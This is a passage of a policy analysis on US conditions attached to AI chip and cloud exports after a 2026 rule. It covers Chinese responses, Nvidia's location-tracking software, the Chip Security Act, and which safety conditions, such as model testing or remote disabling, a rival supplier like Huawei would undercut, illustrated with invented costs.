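There is little sign that Chinese demand moved to other foreign providers in the first weeks after the rule. Moonshot suspended its talks on other new deals, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that Chinese companies were looking for ways into American and European data centres through local firms with no obvious ties to China. If they succeed, the condition will have lost force through evasion, not through competition from a rival supplier.

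Chinese companies plan to spend more on domestic chips. Tencent had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering shifting as much as half of that to Chinese suppliers, according to people quoted in The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. None of the three has settled on an amount, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

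But a larger budget does not increase the supply of chips. Before the rule, Tom's Hardware reported that China's supply of domestically designed AI chips in 2026 would be at most 3.5 million, against demand of well over 5 million. About a million of those chips come from foreign factories, which now need US approval to make advanced chips for Chinese designers. If Tencent buys more of the remaining supply, most of the extra chips will be ones that another Chinese company would have bought.

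Beijing has restricted another substitute, Nvidia's H200 chips. By early November, about 600,000 of them were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government was withholding approval for large imports. This suggests that many of the chips licensed for sale to China did not arrive, and that American conditions were not the only reason.

So far, much of the demand seems to have gone unmet. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has fallen behind schedule on its next model, and Moonshot has warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Alibaba may scale back its long-term plans for data centres. If Chinese companies lost all the computing power they rent abroad, they would need 43% more at home to replace it. They have not lost it all yet, because existing services have until February to get a licence, and BIS may grant some licences.

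Providers have meanwhile been looking for other customers. Sellers have offered thousands of B300s originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*, which names no confirmed buyers. Liquid Compute's rental price for a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour. Its chief executive, Ronit Jain, says Asian providers are trying to rent their spare capacity to American companies. He also says the price began to fall in October, before BIS published the rule, so the rule may not explain the whole drop. The price was still 58% higher than a year earlier. A provider that can find new customers at that price has little reason to risk its supply of Nvidia chips by continuing to serve Chinese companies.

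### Chinese cloud companies abroad

A customer outside China that wants to avoid American conditions altogether can use Huawei Cloud, Alibaba Cloud or Tencent Cloud, which all sell services abroad. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* mentions that TAMM, a government services platform in the UAE, runs on Tencent Cloud, and that Huawei Cloud is helping the Saudi government build a data platform. This kind of work, like Unit 8200's archive, depends mainly on storage and ordinary processors, which Chinese companies can supply in quantity.

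Chinese cloud providers have much less to offer a customer that needs advanced AI chips. Under BIS guidance (2026), exporters need a licence to supply such chips to any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, even for use in another country. Tencent therefore cannot fill an overseas data centre with B300s unless the exporter has a licence. If it rents them from Oracle or Datasection instead, the November rule applies. Huawei Cloud can offer its own Ascend chips, but only in the small numbers that Huawei can spare.

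Customers should therefore find it easiest to escape American conditions on cloud services when they need no advanced chips. A government that objects to an American provider's rules on surveillance could move an archive of phone calls to a Chinese cloud and lose little computing power, though it might worry about the Chinese government's access to the data. A developer training a large model would find it much harder to leave.

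Lawfare suggests requiring Gulf governments to replace Chinese cloud providers with American ones in return for continued access to chips, so that the stronger American position in chips makes up for the weaker one in ordinary cloud services. The July rule for the UAE appears to contain no such requirement. Adding one would increase what Gulf governments must accept in return for chips, and so use up leverage that Washington might want for customer checks or for conditions on AI models.

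## Which safety conditions a rival would undercut first

A buyer with a better alternative will first refuse the conditions it finds most burdensome. Most conditions on chips and cloud computing so far aim to keep them from China. Several proposals would use the same leverage to make AI development safer. They differ greatly in how much they would burden the buyer and how easily a supplier could check whether the buyer had complied.

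### Chips in return for safety rules

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed an agreement loosely modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Members would hold the most advanced AI systems in their territory to common safety standards, probably starting with pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities. The countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits with the others, for instance through cash or subsidised access to models. Members would also coordinate their export controls so that countries outside the agreement could not get the chips or cloud computing to build dangerous systems. They could expel a country that broke the rules, and it would then lose its access too.

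O'Keefe describes the shared benefits as compensation for the burden of regulation, and expects them to compete with Chinese technology offers with fewer rules attached. In the bargaining formula, these benefits raise A, the value of the supplier's offer. But a country that receives chips or model weights could leave the agreement and keep them. Access to models that run in another member's data centre is safer to share, because the other members can withdraw it.

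O'Keefe suggested extending export controls to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of dangerous models. The United States has since extended its controls to cloud computing, but it acted alone and targeted China rather than countries without safety rules. Holland & Knight note that the November 2026 rule removed the export control on model weights, a control BIS had never enforced. The published terms of the July 2026 rule for the UAE concern ownership, investment and export compliance, not the testing of AI models.

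### Cloud providers as inspectors

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers do part of a regulator's work. Providers would help protect their customers' models from theft and record who rents large amounts of computing power. They would also check customers' reports against their own data and cut off customers that broke the rules. Only the few customers able to train the most advanced models would face these checks.

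Billing data already allow a rough check. If a customer rents N chips for a time t, each chip can perform f operations a second, and the work uses a share u of that speed, then the total computing power used is

C = N × f × u × t

At the time, the US threshold for reporting a training run was 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues say this would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of full speed. Under the same assumptions, the H100's rated speed of about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second implies about 38,000 chips. A provider could hardly overlook a customer of either size. But a developer might split the work among several providers, so Heim and colleagues want providers to share information and to monitor how fast a customer uses computing power as well as the total.

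A provider can probably tell from network traffic and power use whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, but it would need to see the customer's code and data to tell whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Some chips have a sealed area that could let a customer prove it ran a test without revealing the model, but as of 2024 nobody had fully demonstrated this method in commercial use.

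The proposal built on President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required developers to report large training runs. It also told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finished the rule for cloud providers.

The November 2026 rule revived the customer checks for a security purpose, with a far lower threshold. About 750 H100s reach that threshold, and they would need more than 12 years to perform 10²⁶ operations at 34% of full speed. The rule therefore covers Chinese customers much too small to train a leading model from scratch. It did not revive the general duty to report large training runs.

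### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would require chip makers to share credible information about diversion.

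*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic without legal training, quotes the committee's text, which would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including location signals and "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that an operator could hide evidence before an audit it expects. The department would have a year after enactment to require a method, up from 180 days in the original bill.

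The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

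The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last senator whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, whose provisions on remote access could settle some of the legal doubts about the November rule.

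In early November, before the law required it, Nvidia reportedly began to require new official cloud partners in Southeast Asia to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software. In return, partner status gives these companies preferred access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

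The software can estimate a chip's location from how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. For Nvidia's two latest generations, the software also confirms cryptographically that the chips are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). This second check matters because US prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors, as Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports.

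Fleet Intelligence so far monitors just over 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Nvidia has not announced a penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A neocloud that dislikes the requirement could also buy from AMD. The Chip Security Act would close that gap by covering every American maker of advanced chips.

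### Suspicion of a hidden switch

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. The United States had allowed sales to resume about two weeks earlier. The regulator said unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia had "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). It also referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Tang (2025) noted in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that the Chip Security Act had not moved since its introduction, so Beijing was objecting partly to a condition that had only been proposed.

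Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argued that a built-in switch would be a gift to hackers. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government access and proved to have serious flaws. It accepted optional software that users control, such as tools for finding a lost phone.

Within two weeks, Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Officials also had other reasons. Semafor's *Beijing warns against buying Nvidia's H20 chips* (2025) reports that they called the chips poor quality, and TechRadar (2025) links the guidance to Lutnick's remarks about making Chinese developers dependent. Beijing was also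 promoting domestic chips.

The episode shows that suspicion of a hidden control can give a government a reason, or at least an excuse, to turn a supplier away. It is weaker evidence that companies feared hidden controls, because exporters later applied to ship millions of advanced chips to Chinese companies, which they would be unlikely to do without willing buyers.

Nvidia's reply is also less reassuring now that foreign neoclouds must install its monitoring software. According to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, the software cannot switch off a chip. But a government that worried about hidden controls in 2025 may wonder what Nvidia or Washington will require next.

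### What each condition costs, and who can check it

**Customer checks** take staff time and lose business, which matters little to an operator with a few well-known tenants but a lot to one that depends on Chinese customers. The checks give the operator some protection against fraud and may help it borrow, since Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies that finance data centres to review customers too. A supplier can inspect the records, but a customer may hide behind a shell company. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose chip imports and power use. Those figures could then be compared with the operator's own.

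**Reports of training runs** burden developers little, apart from some loss of commercial secrecy, and don't affect customers that never train a large model. Developers also gain little from them. A cloud provider can check reports of large runs, but Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with close financial ties to a developer may help it hide a run.

**Incident reports** can bring embarrassment, lawsuits and lost customers, so each developer would rather keep its own accidents quiet, even though it would benefit from reading about the others'. A supplier will often learn of an unreported incident only if an employee or a victim speaks out.

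**Model testing** takes staff and computing power, but its main drawback for the developer is probably delay, and a bad result could stop a release. Testing may also let the developer find faults before its customers do. For now, a chip supplier or cloud provider has to trust the developer's claim that it ran the tests.

**Protecting model weights** benefits the buyer most directly, because a thief who copies a model takes something expensive. Ordinary security is cheap, but Heim and colleagues think it can stop only opportunists, not expert attackers with ample resources. Defending against those experts may mean restricting researchers' access to their own models. Inspectors can examine the defences, but an operator may relax them afterwards.

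**Location checks** through Fleet Intelligence are free, and the operator also learns about faults and idle machines. The checks reveal where the operator's chips are, which matters more to a defence ministry than to a company that advertises its data centre locations. This condition is among the easiest of the eight to check after delivery, because a chip that stops responding is a warning. But the checks do not show who is using a chip over the internet.

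**Remote disabling** would let a supplier switch off chips it had already sold. In the earlier example, a buyer that owned its chips and broke a condition could lose only parts and future orders worth 20. If the supplier could also switch off chips still worth 75, the buyer could lose 95. The supplier could then enforce its other conditions much more easily, but the buyer would depend on it for the life of the chips and get only some protection against theft in return. The Chip Security Act's supporters avoid the idea, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American campaign group, stresses that location checks don't require a kill switch.

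**Bans on Chinese equipment** force some buyers to replace working networks and storage, and may annoy Beijing. G42 reportedly agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. A buyer worried about Chinese spying gains some security from the ban. Inspectors can check a site for Chinese equipment, but the owner may keep using it elsewhere. As Chinese products improve, buyers give up more by accepting the ban, and their alternative to American chips also gets better.

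### Two illustrations

The table assigns each condition an invented cost, net of any benefit to the buyer. Each buyer's gain from American chips before conditions is set at 100, so the two columns use different scales. The costs are additive, and the supplier makes one final offer.

| Condition | Government, 2,000 chips | Campus, 100,000 chips | Chance of detecting a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | 1 | 8 | Medium |
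| Training-run reports | 0 | 2 | High for large runs |
| Incident reports | 3 | 4 | Low |
| Model testing | 4 | 10 | Low |
| Protection of weights | −2 | 5 | Medium |
| Location checks | 6 | 1 | High |
| Ban on Chinese equipment | 30 | 10 | High on site |
| Remote disabling | 45 | 40 | High |
| Total | 87 | 80 | |

In **Illustration 1**, a government wants about 2,000 Huawei Ascend 950s, or about 300 Nvidia B300s, to run trained models on state data. It already has Huawei network equipment, so a ban on Huawei equipment would be expensive. It fears a 15% chance that Washington would one day switch off its chips, which would cost public services 300, so the expected cost of accepting remote disabling is 45.

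Huawei's chips would be worth 110 to the government and cost 30. The chance of delivery is 90%, because the order is tiny compared with Huawei's output. Switching costs 8, and there is a 10% chance of an American penalty that would cost the government 40. The value of Huawei's offer is therefore

B = 0.9 × (110 − 30) − 8 − 0.1 × 40 = 60

and the costliest package the government will accept is c* = 100 − 60 = 40.

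The first six conditions cost 12 together, so the government would accept all of them. Adding the equipment ban brings the total to 42, slightly more than the government would accept. The supplier could keep the ban by dropping location checks, which would reduce the total to 36. Remote disabling costs more than 40 by itself, so the government would reject it. Without Huawei's offer, the limit c* would be 100, and the government would accept all eight conditions.

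Some of the surviving conditions achieve little here. The government's chips would need about a decade to perform the 10²⁶ operations that trigger the reporting duty, so the government would never have a training run to report. Losing that duty would hardly matter if the government bought from Huawei instead, although it could still run a dangerous model that someone else had trained.

Suspicion alone could also lose the sale. If the government were certain that the American chips contained a secret switch, it would value them at 55 instead of 100. It would then choose Huawei's offer, worth 60, even if the American supplier imposed no conditions. With the six low-burden conditions in place, it would choose Huawei once it thought the chance of a secret switch was above about 62%.

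**Illustration 2: a campus that wants 100,000 of the newest chips.** A company plans to train and rent out models on Nvidia's Rubin chips. Matching their 4-bit speed would take 1.75 million Ascend 950s, more than Huawei will make in 2026. Suppose Huawei's chips would be worth 100 and cost 40, with a 5% chance that they all arrive and a switching cost of 20. Even without an American penalty,

B = 0.05 × (100 − 40) − 20 = −17

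so c* is 100. All eight conditions survive, at a total cost of 80. The cost of 10 for model testing assumes that it delays each year's work by about five weeks.

This result depends on the supplier being able to refuse to negotiate. If the two sides exchange offers and divide the gain equally, the campus will accept a burden of at most 50. It would then reject remote disabling but still accept the other seven conditions, which impose a burden of 40. A better offer from Huawei would also undercut remote disabling first. The campus would reject the full package once Huawei's offer was worth more than 20, but would keep accepting the other seven conditions until that offer was worth more than 60.

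The order changes after the chips arrive. Suppose the campus still needs future chips and support worth 60 from the supplier, but the supplier has only a 10% chance of detecting missing tests and cutting the campus off. The expected loss from skipping tests is 6, less than the 10 that testing costs, so the campus stops testing even without a rival. If sealed chips could raise that chance to 50%, the expected loss would be 30 and the campus would keep testing. A rival able to replace 45 of the 60 would then reduce the expected loss to 7.5, and the campus would stop testing.

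In these examples, competition first removes remote disabling and equipment bans from the contract. Model testing and incident reporting are more likely to stay in the contract but fail in practice. If the supplier improved its offer by 10, the government's limit would rise to 50, which is enough to keep the equipment ban but not remote disabling. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests something similar for chip makers, with easier export rules for chips that have built-in safety features.

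### Would common standards remove the problem?

Common safety standards would currently be most effective at constraining the largest buyers. O'Keefe points out that TSMC makes about 90% of advanced AI chips and that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. If the United States and its allies imposed the same safety rules, a developer that needed 100,000 of the newest chips would have almost no other supplier.

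Allies may not agree on common rules, however. Heim and colleagues warn that some countries may use lax rules to attract data centres, as Ireland used low corporate taxes to attract multinationals. Countries such as India, Japan and Britain also want their own computing capacity, which could make them less interested in common rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) predicted that making separate deals with each country instead would lead to dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, more than the US government could handle.

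Heim and colleagues suggest copying the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Countries have a strong reason to follow those standards because their access to the American banking system depends on it. Access to chips could provide a similar incentive, but only while the United States and its partners lead in making them.

Smaller buyers can already turn to Huawei, so for them the rules need China's support. If Huawei imposed the same six low-burden conditions in Illustration 1, its offer would fall from 60 to 48 and the limit on American conditions would rise to 52, enough to keep the equipment ban as well. Huawei would never join that ban. O'Keefe thinks the agreement would be "seriously weakened" if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside.

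China might accept some of these conditions. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, along with the United States, and the two governments later agreed to work on reducing AI risks. Since 2023, China has also required companies to assess the security of generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. But that rule partly serves political censorship, and it applies to services in China, so it does not require foreign governments to test the models they run on Huawei's chips.

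China has the most reason to adopt conditions that prevent accidents or keep dangerous models from criminals, such as testing, incident reporting and protection of model weights. Rival suppliers can have a common interest in preventing a disaster, as with nuclear exports. China has no such interest in location checks designed to keep American chips out of China, and its reaction to the H20 chip suggests it would resist any control that Washington could operate.

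Even shared rules on testing would need better verification than exists now. If nobody can tell whether a customer ran the tests, Huawei or an American cloud provider could adopt the American standard and let its customers ignore it. Sealed chips might help, but each government would have to trust hardware that the other country's companies designed.
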